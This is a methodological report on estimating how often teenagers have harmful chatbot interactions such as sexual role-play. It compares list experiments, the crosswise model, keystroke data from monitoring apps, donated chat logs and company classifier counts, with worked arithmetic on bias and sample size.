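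A list experiment does not protect teenagers whose answer is "all" or "none". If the list has four harmless items plus sexual role-play, a teenager who answers "5" has admitted to the role-play, and one who answers "0" has denied it. In a hypothetical treatment group, 400 teenagers, or 8%, have done the role-play, and one in sixteen of them has also done all four harmless things. Those 25 should answer "5", and if they say "4" instead, the estimate falls to 7.5%. Replacing two of the harmless items with one that applies to 90% of teenagers and one that applies to 10% would cut the 25 to nine. An answer of "4" is also partly revealing, because about 26% of the teenagers who truthfully give it have done the role-play, compared with 8% of the whole group.

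### What the subtraction assumes

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, name two assumptions behind list experiments. "No design effects" means that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people count the other items. "No liars" means that everyone to whom the sensitive item applies counts it. If the item applies to 8% of teenagers and half of them leave it out, the estimate is 4%, the same as from a direct question that half of them answer falsely. If they all count it but 5% of the treatment group leave out one harmless item, the estimate is 3%.

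Whether teenagers answer honestly depends on what they believe about the list. Blair and colleagues argue that people distort an answer only if they have someone in mind, think this person could learn the answer, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. A list changes only the belief that the person could learn the answer. A girl who doesn't see how giving only a number hides her answer may still expect her mother to work it out. A list also doesn't help people who won't admit the truth to themselves.

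Researchers can partly test for design effects. Without such effects, adding an item either leaves a person's count unchanged or raises it by one. Apart from chance, the share of people who count two items or fewer should then be no larger in the treatment group than in the control group, and no smaller than the share of the control group who count one or fewer. Lépine and colleagues use Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai's test for violations of such limits. The test can miss teenagers who lower their counts out of fear, because others who truthfully add the chatbot item can offset those lower counts.

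Careless respondents distort the estimate in the opposite direction. The *svyExps methods guide*, an introduction to survey experiments, warns that some people give a number that seems reasonable without counting. If they choose at random from the available numbers, their answers average 2 in the control group and 2.5 in the treatment group, which distorts the estimate the same way random ticking does in the crosswise model. If 10% of the invented teenagers do this, the list experiment also gives an estimate of 12.2%.

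### How many teenagers a list needs

Even when both assumptions hold, the harmless items add a lot of noise. In the invented population the harmless count has a variance of 1, and therefore a standard deviation of 1. In a survey of 1,000 teenagers, 500 in each group, the standard error is

√(1 ÷ 500 + (1 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 500) = 0.064

or 6.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for Warner's spinner or the crosswise model. The usual margin of error around an estimate of 8% would run from about −5% to 21%, so the researcher couldn't tell 8% from zero. About one such survey in ten would produce a negative estimate. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 41,000 teenagers. Even if all 10,000 invented teenagers took part, it would be 2 points.

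If 8% of teenagers are affected and half of them deny the behaviour, the direct question has a typical error of 4 points, and a list experiment needs about 2,600 respondents to be more accurate. With 1,000 respondents, the list is more accurate only if more than 80% of affected teenagers would lie when asked directly. The method suits rare behaviours badly because the direct question would be only 8 points too low even if every affected teenager lied, while the random error in a list estimate hardly depends on how common the behaviour is.

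Blair and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from actual surveys. With 2,000 respondents, a true prevalence of 50% and a harmless count of average variance, they calculate a standard error of 4.1 percentage points for a list and 1.1 for a direct question. A list would need 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision. According to the corrected figures in their *Errata*, a list is preferable only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. These thresholds are slightly more favorable to the list than the invented example, because the harmless counts in past experiments had an average variance of 0.75 instead of 1.

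One study compared list estimates with direct answers in 264 experiments where researchers had expected people to misreport. Where researchers expected underreporting, the direct figure was on average only 3.5 percentage points lower than the list estimate. The gap was 8.4 points for vote buying, a subject on which some respondents could fear punishment. Most of these experiments surveyed adults about politics, and the comparison assumes the list estimates are correct, so the averages don't show how much teenagers hide.

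Showing that teenagers hide sexual role-play takes an even larger sample than estimating how common it is. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 respondents, comparing a list experiment with direct questioning has an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if it exceeds 16 percentage points. Detecting the 4-point bias in the invented population would take about 20,000 teenagers.

Peter Aronow and colleagues proposed asking everyone directly and then giving the list only to those who say no, which reduced the variance by 12% to 50% in their applications. For the invented teenagers, it would reduce the variance by only about 4%, because so few admit the behaviour when asked directly.

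### Two lists for each teenager

In the double list design, which Miller also proposed, every teenager answers two lists, A and B, with different harmless items. The researcher randomly chooses which list also contains the chatbot item for each teenager. Those who see it in A are the control group for B, and the others are the control group for A. For each list, the researcher subtracts the control group's mean count from the other group's, then averages the two differences. Because every teenager sees the chatbot item once, the variance is half that of the single list design. It falls further if teenagers with higher counts on A also tend to have higher counts on B, because each count then helps to predict the other.

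| Design | Standard error with 1,000 teenagers (points) | Teenagers needed for a one-point standard error | Teenagers needed to beat the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list, each harmless item applying to half | 6.4 | 41,000 | 2,600 |
| One list, with one common and one rare item | 5.4 | 29,000 | 1,800 |
| Two lists, counts unrelated | 4.6 | 21,000 | 1,300 |
| Two lists, counts correlated at 0.5 | 3.3 | 11,000 | 650 |
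| Crosswise model, p = 0.75 | 2.9 | 8,200 | 490 |

All five rows assume that everyone follows the instructions, and the last column assumes that half of the affected teenagers lie when asked directly. In a survey the size of Hinduja and Patchin's, with 3,466 teenagers, a double list whose two counts are unrelated would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a true rate of 8% from zero, but not from the 4% that a direct question would find.

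The two lists should give the same estimate, so comparing them is another check on honesty. Suppose the true rate is 8%, everyone answers list A first, and 10% of the teenagers become nervous on seeing the chatbot item and lower that count and every later one by one. Only the treatment group sees the item on list A, so that list's estimate is 8 − 10 = −2%. By list B, both groups have seen it and lowered their counts equally, so the estimate is the correct 8%. The average is 3%, and the 10-point gap between the lists indicates a problem. With 1,000 teenagers, however, the gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance alone could produce one this large.

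### Surveys in which the list found more

*Method Matters* (Cullen 2020), a study of violence against women in Rwanda and Nigeria, provides the strongest evidence for list experiments. Cullen randomly assigned each woman to one way of answering, so nobody was asked the same thing twice. Some answered an interviewer face to face, some answered a list with three harmless statements, and in Rwanda some used ACASI. Reported partner violence was lowest face to face, higher with ACASI and highest with the list. The rate from the list was double the rate from the direct methods in Rwanda and up to 39% higher in Nigeria.

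Cullen reasons that audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) mainly relieves shame, while a list experiment also relieves fear of the consequences. If that is right, list experiments could work better than ACASI for teenagers who fear losing their phones. Careless counting could also explain some of the extra reports in Rwanda.

In Rwanda, she found no link between partner violence and conservative community norms when she used direct methods, but a strong one when she used the list. Women in the most conservative villages seem to have hidden more violence. If teenagers in strict families hide more sexual role-play with chatbots, a direct survey would likewise make those families look safer than they are. A list could correct this only with a very large sample. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, two groups must differ by 20 percentage points before a list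 is likely to detect the difference.

The list experiment closest to harmful chatbot interactions concerned cheating with ChatGPT. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) surveyed 1,386 undergraduates, with an average age of 20.3, at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. The university's schools sent the invitations through their own systems, and a student caught cheating twice faced expulsion. The control group saw four harmless items, such as having received a top mark or planning to attend summer courses. Another group saw the same four items plus one about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT.

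The mean count was 1.82 without the cheating item and 2.06 with it, which gives an estimate that 23.7% had cheated. Only 9.6% of the control group admitted cheating when asked directly afterwards. The standard error of the list estimate was 6.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%.

A third group's list included an item about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future. The list experiment estimated that 21.6% of students intended to, close to the 22.5% who said so when asked directly. This is some evidence against careless counting, which should have inflated both list estimates. It also fits the idea that students feel freer to admit a plan than an offence.

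Results for smaller groups are much less reliable. The list estimate for women in their later years of study was about 33%, 43 points higher than for recently enrolled women, whose estimate must therefore have been about −10%. No group can have a negative share of cheaters, so either chance or lowered counts produced that figure.

### Surveys in which counts fell

*Using a List Experiment to Measure Intimate Partner Violence* (Gilligan, Hidrobo and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 1,399 women in rural Ethiopia, divided into four groups. Each woman heard three lists of four statements, and in three of the groups each list also included a fifth statement about emotional, physical or sexual violence by a partner. When asked directly, between 3% and 8% of the women reported each of the nine acts. The list estimates were mostly lower, and some were negative.

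The researchers attribute the low estimates to "fleeing", in which respondents who see the statement about violence lower their counts to avoid any association with it. The estimates were even lower for more severe forms of violence, among women who felt more in control of their lives, and on the list with no other delicate statement. The last pattern suggests that a list for teenagers should include several mildly embarrassing items. Hiding one of these does not bias the estimate as long as both groups do so equally.

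The evidence for fleeing in Ethiopia is weak because none of the differences from the direct answers was statistically significant. With about 350 women in each group, the standard error is probably six or seven percentage points, so chance alone could produce a negative estimate even if the true rate were 5%. A formal test also found no design effects. The abstract of the later version, *Using a list experiment to measure intimate partner violence* (2024), makes the weaker claim that the pattern may reflect fleeing.

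*Is it Time to Put a Moratorium on List Experiments* (Kotsadam and Løvgren, 2025) reports a double list experiment on domestic violence with more than 24,000 people in Norway's national crime survey. On both lists, people reported significantly fewer items when domestic violence was included. Chance can't explain the drop, since the standard error in a sample that large is likely one or two points per list. The true share of victims can't be below zero, so more people must have lowered their counts than added the violence item. Kotsadam and Løvgren found that people at the bottom of the scale couldn't account for the whole drop, and they suggest fleeing as one possible reason.

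According to ideas2evidence, the Norwegian survey's 2020 round used a web questionnaire and received 24,163 answers, so it is very likely the round that Kotsadam and Løvgren analysed. The respondents were therefore probably alone when they answered, and they apparently avoided the subject even without an interviewer present.

List experiments have a mixed record. Gilligan and colleagues cite studies in which they produced higher estimates of partner violence than direct questions in Vietnam, Burkina Faso and the Indian state of Kerala, and others in Peru and Ethiopia that found no difference. In Kerala, the list experiment produced a lower estimate of harassment on public transport than the direct question did.

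A teenager who fears punishment has good reason to flee by entering "0". Suppose a 14-year-old girl who has never had sexual role-play with a chatbot fills in the list on the family computer. She has done three of the harmless things, but she worries that her mother would take a "3" under a list that mentions sex as an admission. Only "0" would rule out role-play. If she enters it, the treatment group's total falls by three, which cancels three truthful reports of role-play by other teenagers. In the invented treatment group, 134 such girls out of 5,000 would be enough to push the estimate below zero.

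A boy who has role-played with a chatbot may do the same, and would probably have more to fear. Fleeing would then be most common among the teenagers it is most important to count. The crosswise model avoids part of this problem because it offers no answer that is an obvious denial.

### Whether teenagers can follow a list

The clearest evidence on adolescents comes from rural Bangladesh. *Measuring gender attitudes using list experiments* (Asadullah, De Cao and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 2,020 girls, with an average age of 17.5, about whether a husband may hit his wife and whether a girl should marry before 18. Both lists had three harmless statements. To avoid counting in her head, each girl held four stones in her right hand behind her back, moved one to her left hand for every statement she agreed with, and told the interviewer how many she had moved. The researchers first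 tried the procedure with ten girls in a Dhaka slum.

When asked directly, about 5% of the girls approved of wife-beating and 2% approved of child marriage. The list experiments estimated approval at 30% and 24%, with standard errors of about 3 points. No girl answered "0" to either list, so few can have been choosing numbers at random, but this doesn't rule out girls who lost track and settled on "2" or "3".

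The answers to the child-marriage list show how harmless items can fail to protect people:

| Statements the girl agreed with | Three harmless statements | Same three plus child marriage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 28.9% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| 4 | not possible | 5.1% |

More than half of the control group agreed with all three harmless statements. A girl who agreed with all three and also favoured child marriage had to answer "4", which revealed her view. Only 5.1% answered "4", or about 10% of the girls who agreed with all three. Adding the child-marriage statement also reduced the share of girls answering "2" or below from 47.4% to 31.3%. The 16-point difference consists of girls who moved from "2" to "3" because they favoured child marriage, and they make up 38% of those who agreed with two harmless statements.

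Some of the gap between 10% and 38% may reflect a real difference in opinion, because girls who agreed that school matters and that daughters are as welcome as sons probably approve less of child marriage. Some of it probably comes from girls hiding their approval, in which case the true figure is higher than 24%.

The development organisation BRAC had set up clubs in a randomly chosen half of the villages to teach girls about their rights. Girls in both sets of villages were equally likely to approve of wife-beating when asked directly, but the list estimate of approval was about 11 points higher in villages with clubs. The researchers conclude that the clubs taught girls to hide their approval. But hiding it should have lowered the direct figure, not raised the list estimate. Either the clubs increased approval, which seems unlikely, or the difference arose by chance or from how the girls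 responded to the list.

The researchers used a single list for each subject, so they couldn't settle such doubts by comparing the girls' answers to two lists. Chuang and colleagues used double lists in a study in Côte d'Ivoire and found that the two lists gave significantly different estimates for most of the sensitive behaviours.

Young adults have also answered lists by telephone. *The impact of COVID-19 lockdowns on physical domestic violence* (2025) used a double list to estimate that 8.3% of Peruvians aged 18 to 26 had experienced an increase in physical violence at home during the 2020 lockdowns. The estimate was 23.6% among those who had reported domestic violence in person in 2016. Careless counting would not be expected to depend on answers given four years earlier, so many respondents must have counted properly.

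This evidence does not show that younger children can answer a list. The Bangladeshi girls were at least about 15 at the time. In the Malawi trial, about one in ten younger children misunderstood even an ordinary question. A list also requires a child to add up their answers and trust that the total hides them.

There is no well-known list experiment on minors' use of companion chatbots. A researcher planning one could first ask participants how many statements are true in a practice list that has the same correct total for everyone, such as "Paris is in France", "A week has nine days", "Ice is cold" and "Cats can read". A teenager who doesn't answer "2" either hasn't understood the task or isn't trying.

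Trust has to be tested differently, by asking teenagers to explain in their own words what a parent could learn from the number they gave. In the survey itself, the placebo item about Antarctica could reveal careless counting, but only in a very large sample. If 10% of the teenagers picked numbers at random, 5% of the sample would appear to have made the trip, and detecting that reliably would take about 12,500 respondents with a single list or 6,300 with a double one.

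## Records from children's devices and donated chats

All the methods so far depend on teenagers' answers, which distort the estimate when teenagers forget an interaction, misunderstand the question or are frightened by it. Researchers can avoid these problems by reading what children wrote to the chatbot. They get this text from monitoring apps that parents install on their children's phones or from chatbot users who donate their chat histories. These records are still selective, because parents choose whether to buy a monitoring app, children can often get around it, and donors choose which chats to hand over.

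### A keyboard that records what children type

Maheux and colleagues analysed what 3,363 US users aged 17 or under typed into 88 generative-AI apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had all installed Aura, a paid app for monitoring a child's phone or tablet. Aura offers an optional keyboard that records keystrokes, and the study covers only children who had turned it on and used at least one of the 88 apps. Of these children, 98.6% had Apple devices. Apple restricts what other apps can record from its built-in keyboard, so researchers who want keystrokes from iPhones have to install a substitute keyboard. *Longitudinal patterns of digital parenting restrictions and adolescent screen use*, which uses data from a large American study of adolescent development, describes the same workaround.

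The researchers counted user-app-days (one child, one app, one day). They chose whole days because chat sessions vary greatly in length and shorter windows would have split long conversations. A user-app-day received the label of every theme that appeared in it at least once, so an afternoon of homework questions followed by a short sexual scene counts as both tool use and sexual role-play.

The researchers had 42,355 user-app-days to label and used an OpenAI model for most of the work. They read samples, drew up 11 themes and wrote instructions for the model. To test it, two people each labelled 200 records, including 40 that they both labelled, and settled their disagreements. This gave 360 different records for the test.

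The two people's average kappa on the shared records was 0.704. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a theme appears on 15% of days, two coders who assigned it at random at that rate would agree on 74.5% of days, mostly because both would leave it out. In that case, a kappa of 0.704 means the actual coders agreed on about 92% of days.

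The model's macro-F1 was 0.807. F1 falls both when the model misses true cases and when it raises false alarms:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all themes. The score is respectable, but it doesn't show whether the model labels too many days or too few. The model found sexual role-play on 15.1% of days. If its F1 for that theme was 0.807, the true share could range from about 10%, if all its errors were false alarms, to about 22%, if they were all misses. Correcting the figure would require the model's sensitivity and specificity for each theme, as with company counts.

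| Theme | Share of users | Share of user-app-days | Days per user with the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool | 83.1% | 62.2% | 9.4 |
| Friend-like conversation | 25.3% | 6.2% | 3.1 |
| Violence | 20.9% | 15.3% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 16.2% | 15.1% | 11.8 |
| Sexual content | 15.7% | 3.2% | 2.6 |
| Romantic role-play | 14.8% | 8.4% | 7.1 |
| Support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 12.4% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
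| Support for anger or frustration | 8.2% | 1.5% | 2.3 |

Children typed the most words on days when their chats included violence, followed by days with sexual and then romantic role-play. These three themes often occurred on the same day, and the coders noticed many messages that combined sex with violence. Some of those scenes probably involved coercion, which the coders didn't label as a separate theme. Readers can't judge borderline cases because the researchers made up all the published examples to protect the children's privacy.

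Apps marketed for companionship, such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI, had high shares of role-play. But more than 100 users engaged in romantic role-play with ChatGPT, and more than 450 talked to it as a friend. A count limited to apps marketed for companionship would have missed these users.

### Fifteen percent of days is not 15% of children

Suppose 100 children use a chatbot app. Ninety-five of them use it on 4 days each, which makes 380 user-app-days, and the other five use it on 100 days each, which makes 500. If the five heavy users engaged in sexual role-play on 132 of their days, about a quarter, and nobody else did, it would appear on 15% of the 880 user-app-days, although only 5% of the children had ever tried it. The share of days can also understate the share of children. If 60 of the light users each tried it once and nobody else did, it would appear on 7% of days but involve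 60% of the children.

Use in the Aura data was similarly uneven. The average user had 12.6 user-app-days, but the median was 4 and the maximum was 364. The less active half of users had at most 4 each, so they accounted for at most 16% of the total. Users who had sexual role-play averaged nearly as many days of it as the average user had for all purposes. The share of users who had sexual role-play happens to be close to the share of days that included it, but the two shares are not close for most other themes.

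In its press release on the study, Aura calls the shares of user-app-days shares of "conversations", although one day can contain several conversations. It also says that 11–19% of the conversations of children under 12 included "sexual or romantic role-play". In the paper, that range is for sexual role-play alone, and the range for romantic role-play is 6–14%.

Earlier Aura figures have different denominators. In September 2025, Aura (2025) announced that sexual or romantic role-play was the most common use of AI companions, but this analysis covered only conversations with companion chatbots, so it would have left out most homework help. In December, Aura (2025) published a report that combined monitoring data with a survey of parents and children. According to VICE's *kids are using ai chatbots for violence*, the report found that 42% of minors who used AI did so for companionship or role-play,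 and that 37% of those had engaged in violent scenarios. That is 15.5% of the minors who used AI, which is comparable to the 20.9% of users with violence in the later paper, not the 15.3% of days.

Shares of users are closer to prevalence, but they depend on how long each child was observed. The 16.2% who had sexual role-play did so at least once in a period of up to nine months, so the figure isn't comparable with a 30-day rate. The researchers observed some children for much longer than others, which gave them more chances to record both real incidents and false positives. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of days as sexual role-play, a child with 4 user-app-days would have a 4% chance of being wrongly counted, and a child with 100 would have a 63% chance.

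### Younger children, sadness and self-harm

Role-play and violence were more common among younger users. Among those under 12, between 11% and 19% of user-app-days included sexual role-play, depending on age, and 15–24% included violence. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, 2–8% included sexual or romantic role-play and 6–8% included violence. The older group used chatbots as tools on 80% of days.

This is weak evidence that younger children are more often involved, because the comparison is between shares of days and the younger groups are small. The study had 122 ten-year-olds, who had 1,196 user-app-days in total. If sexual role-play appeared on 19% of those, that would be 227 days, fewer than the busiest user in the study had alone. Some of the activity recorded for the youngest children was also probably someone else's. The app takes each child's age from the birth year that a parent enters,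 and eight users were recorded as one year old. Either the parent made a mistake or another family member was typing, in which case an older brother's role-play on a shared tablet, for example, would be counted as a small child's.

Maheux and colleagues suggest that younger children who already take risks may attract more parental monitoring, while older ones may be better at avoiding it, for example by using a friend's phone.

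The study found that 12.4% of users had turned to a chatbot when sad, anxious or lonely. The researchers were surprised that so few had, and they suggest that some children may cope with distress through role-play instead of asking for help. The coding scheme has no theme for self-harm, so a message about suicide would presumably count as support for sadness, or as violence if it described an injury. Nobody can separate these messages from the published totals, so the largest record of what children type to chatbots provides no estimate of exchanges related to self-harm.

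### What the keyboard misses

Aura's keyboard records only the child's side of the conversation, so it can't show who introduced sexual material. It also misses most coercion by a chatbot, because guilt-tripping and threats would appear in the chatbot's replies.

Children could turn the keyboard off at any time, so a day without data may mean either that the child didn't use a chatbot or that the child typed on the ordinary keyboard. Suppose that of the 800 invented teenagers who had sexual role-play in the past 30 days, 400 did so on one day and 400 on twelve days. If the recording keyboard is on for a random half of the days, it will catch about 200 of the first group and nearly all of the second. The estimate will be 6% instead of 8%, and the missing teenagers will be the occasional users. Surveys may instead miss more of the heavy users, if those teenagers have more to fear from admitting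 their use. Maheux and colleagues expect that some teenagers turn the keyboard off in order to role-play, and the keyboard will miss them however often they do it.

The study also leaves out chatbots inside other apps, such as Snapchat's and Meta's, chatbots used in a web browser, and anything a child says aloud. It therefore misses a teenager's role-play with an Instagram character or on a laptop.

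The data also exclude families who don't buy monitoring software. Aura cost between $4.99 and $15.99 a month at the time, and the researchers know nothing about the families except the child's age. They argue that closely supervised children probably have fewer risky conversations, so the study's figures are likely too low. But some parents buy the app because they have already found something alarming, which would make the figures too high. Without a comparison group of unmonitored children, nobody knows which effect is larger.

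Six of the nine authors work for Aura, which sells parents protection against the dangers the study describes, and two of the six own shares in the company. The paper discloses this. The conflict of interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but it would matter less if outsiders could recode the messages. They can't, because the researchers keep the raw data private to protect the children and share only aggregate figures on request.

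TECHWISE, a further study with the same app, will follow families over time. According to its protocol, *Technology Effects and Child Health*, it uses the unmodified commercial version, so it will presumably have the same gaps in what the keyboard records.

### How many monitored children use chatbot apps

The keystroke study includes only chatbot users, so its percentages can't be applied to children in general without an estimate of how many use AI apps. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) provide one from the same company's data in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*. Of 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 with at least 14 days of keyboard records between September 2024 and April 2025, 2,072 (31.9%) had used a generative-AI app.

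| Age | Children | Used a generative-AI app |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 215 | 5.6% |
| 8–9 | 522 | 9.4% |
| 10–12 | 2,366 | 20.5% |
| 13–14 | 2,139 | 42.0% |
| 15–17 | 1,246 | 50.4% |

Nearly four in five of the users had used ChatGPT. Far fewer had used PolyBuzz (8.3%) or Character.AI (6.2%). Here too, a few children accounted for much of the use. The median user spent 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds) a day on these apps. The mean was 2.37 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours.

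Among the monitored children, 31.9% used chatbots, and 16.2% of chatbot users had sexual role-play. Together, these figures suggest that about 5% of all the monitored children had sexual role-play with a chatbot at some point. This estimate is rough because the two samples cover different months and the researchers selected them differently. Reporting the result as "16% of kids" would roughly triple the estimate.

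The researchers found their results similar to those of a nationally representative poll, in which 51% of 13- to 18-year-olds reported using generative AI, and took this as a sign that their sample may not be badly biased. But they also think their own figures are too low, because the app misses use in a browser. Figures that miss some use should be lower than an accurate poll's, so the similarity may mean that the monitored children use chatbots more than others do, or that the poll's respondents understated their use.

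The families chose to buy the app, so using existing customers' data does not remove all self-selection bias, although the paper says it does. It does remove the choice of whether to join a study, since an ethics board waived consent and no child had to agree.

### Chats that users donate

Donated chat histories contain the chatbot's replies, which the keyboard can't capture. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used them in a study of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. After a ten-minute survey, participants could install a browser extension that saved their conversations as a file on their own computer. They could remove anything sensitive from the file before uploading it. The study paid $4 for the survey and another $20 for the chats. 237 people (21%) donated 4,664 sessions with 464,687 messages.

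Zhang and colleagues compared what people said about themselves with the chats they donated. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship. Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

These percentages don't show that people lied, because someone who mainly wants entertainment can truthfully say so and still have had one affectionate conversation. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that 47.8% of those who had not chosen companionship as their main use still had a companionship conversation. That fits with 92.9% overall only if about 86% of the donors had chosen companionship, and nothing else in the paper suggests that they had.

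Researchers could measure denial by asking people whether they had engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot in the past 30 days and then checking their chat logs for the same period. No published study appears to have done this with minors.

The few collections from young people are very small. For *YouthSafe* (2025), Yu, Liu and colleagues got a parent's consent over a video call, then met each young person online, explained how to export the chats and let them pick the parts they were willing to share. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21, eleven of them under 18, provided 344 conversations. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) also describes 344 chat logs, from 11 participants whom the researchers interviewed apart from their parents. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses 253 Character.AI logs from 11 people aged 13 to 21. The matching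 numbers suggest that these papers draw largely on one collection, so their totals shouldn't be added together.

*YouthSafe* divided the chats into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled 918 of them (23%) unsafe. That percentage is weak evidence of how common harmful interactions are, because the exchanges came from 15 people who had chosen what to show, and "unsafe" covered 91 types of risk, including bias and emotional dependence. The chats are more useful for studying what happens within a conversation. They include both sides, so the researchers could distinguish cases in which the chatbot introduced a sexual undertone from cases in which it escalated something the user had begun.

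In interviews, the researchers showed excerpts from the 253 Character.AI logs to parents and child development experts and asked what worried them. Parents tended to rate a conversation as high risk as soon as suicide or flirting came up, while experts looked for repetition over time. Prevalence figures follow the parents' approach, since they count a child after one such conversation. Reflecting the experts' concern would also require the number of days on which each child had these conversations, which logs can provide but most survey questions don't.

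Researchers may also discard the conversations that matter most for counting harm. *When Chatbots Accommodate* began with 553 donated transcripts, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika, and kept 145. To study how chatbots respond to sincere distress, the researchers removed role-play in which users spoke as fictional characters and chats that barely went beyond a greeting. This left 98 of the 496 Character.AI transcripts, about a fifth. The filter made sense for that question, but it would have removed much of the evidence needed to study sexual role-play. The transcripts also lack the settings behind each character, so a reader can't tell whether its creator designed it to flirt.

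### Who donates and what they delete

People can drop out of a donation study by declining to donate, or by agreeing and then not donating. In *Assessing mobile instant messenger networks with donated data*, a study of WhatsApp users, better-educated people were somewhat more likely both to agree and to follow through. Findings on how social media use relates to donation are mixed. *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* cites one study in which Facebook users who donated reported using it about as often as those who did not, and another in which heavier social media users were more willing to donate.

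Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern for companion chatbots. Single people, long-standing users and those who said they confided more in chatbots were more likely to donate their chats. More intensive users were less likely to, with the odds falling by about 43% for each point on the intensity scale. The table reporting this result contradicts the accompanying text, which describes donors as more intensive users, and the contradiction remains in the supplement to the published article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. If the table is right, donated chats under-represent the heaviest users.

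The researchers used a Heckman selection model to reduce this bias. The model estimates each person's chance of donating, then adjusts the results for it. Their version predicts donation from gender, age, relationship status and length of use. It leaves out intensity and willingness to confide, which were both clearly linked to donating in the other analysis. It also can't restore a conversation that a donor removed.

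All of these donors were adults, and several things could make teenagers' donations more selective. A parent usually has to consent and so knows the chats exist. Zhang and colleagues' method required a computer and some technical confidence. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, which reports a feasibility trial, notes that very little is known about how young people view donation, and that they may understand less than adults about what happens to their data.

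Deletion is harder to study than refusal. Unless the export tool records deletions, a log from which a boy has removed his sexual role-play looks the same as the log of a boy who never had any. Refusal can bias an estimate even if nobody deletes anything. Suppose a researcher surveys 10,000 teenagers, of whom 800 have had sexual role-play with a chatbot but only 400 admit it, and then asks them all for their logs. One in ten of those who denied it donate their logs, as do one in five of everyone else. The logs then come from 1,840 unaffected teenagers, 80 who admitted the role-play and 40 who denied it. They contain 120 cases, of which the survey found 80, so the survey question seems to have a sensitivity of 67%. Dividing the survey's 4% by 0.67 gives 6%, still below the true 8%.

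If half of those 40 also remove the role-play before uploading their chats, the logs contain 100 cases, the survey's apparent sensitivity rises to 80%, and the corrected estimate falls to 5%. The survey then looks more accurate than it is because the same teenagers hid the role-play from both the survey and the logs.

An export tool could reduce this problem by counting the messages a donor removes without keeping their text. It could also apply local differential privacy, so that only a yes or no with random noise added leaves the teenager's device. Some teenagers who would refuse to share the conversation might agree to that.

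## Company counts of harmful conversations

A keyboard app or a donation study reaches a few thousand users at most. Chatbot companies store both sides of every conversation, so they can count harmful interactions across all their users, including teenagers who would never answer a survey or donate a chat. But nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a classifier has to label them. When the behaviour is rare, the classifier's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, and companies rarely publish how often their classifiers are wrong.

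### From chats to a percentage

To count harmful conversations, a company first defines them in writing. OpenAI calls its definitions taxonomies. They are detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how the chatbot should reply, and outside clinicians review them. A definition has to settle how to handle a user who is writing a story about a suicidal soldier or is worried about a friend.

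A classifier then applies the definition. The crudest kind looks for words on a list. Character.AI used this kind to decide when to refer users to help for suicide or self-harm, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026 by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A list that includes the word "suicide" could match a pupil's essay on Romeo and Juliet but miss a message from a girl who says she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. A language model is more likely to tell the two apart. It usually gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a conversation counts.

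The choice of threshold can change the result more than any change in users' behaviour. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users (0.15%) talk about suicide in a given week, and the company tries three thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 98% | 143 | 1,997 | 2.14% |
| Middle | 80% | 99.5% | 120 | 499 | 0.62% |
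| High | 50% | 99.95% | 75 | 50 | 0.12% |

The high threshold comes closest to the true 0.15%, but only because the 50 false alarms offset most of the 75 missed cases. Thresholds also make it harder to compare minors with adults. Character.AI told eSafety that the classifiers in its under-18 version filtered out a larger share of content on harmful topics. A stricter filter would give minors a higher flagged share than adults even if both groups wrote the same things.

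Next, people read a sample of the conversations to find out how often the classifier is right. Finally, the company chooses a unit and a period. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began a study of how people ask for personal guidance with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. It then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations and kept heavy users from dominating the result. However, one conversation per user is not enough to measure prevalence, because a user with one harmful conversation in twenty would have only a 5% chance of being counted.

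### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

The best-known company counts are the percentages OpenAI published in October 2025 for three kinds of distress among all ChatGPT users. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that these percentages represent many people, since more than 800 million use ChatGPT each week.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
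|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the share with at least one of these signs is between 0.15% and 0.37%. OpenAI called the figures its best estimates and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable.

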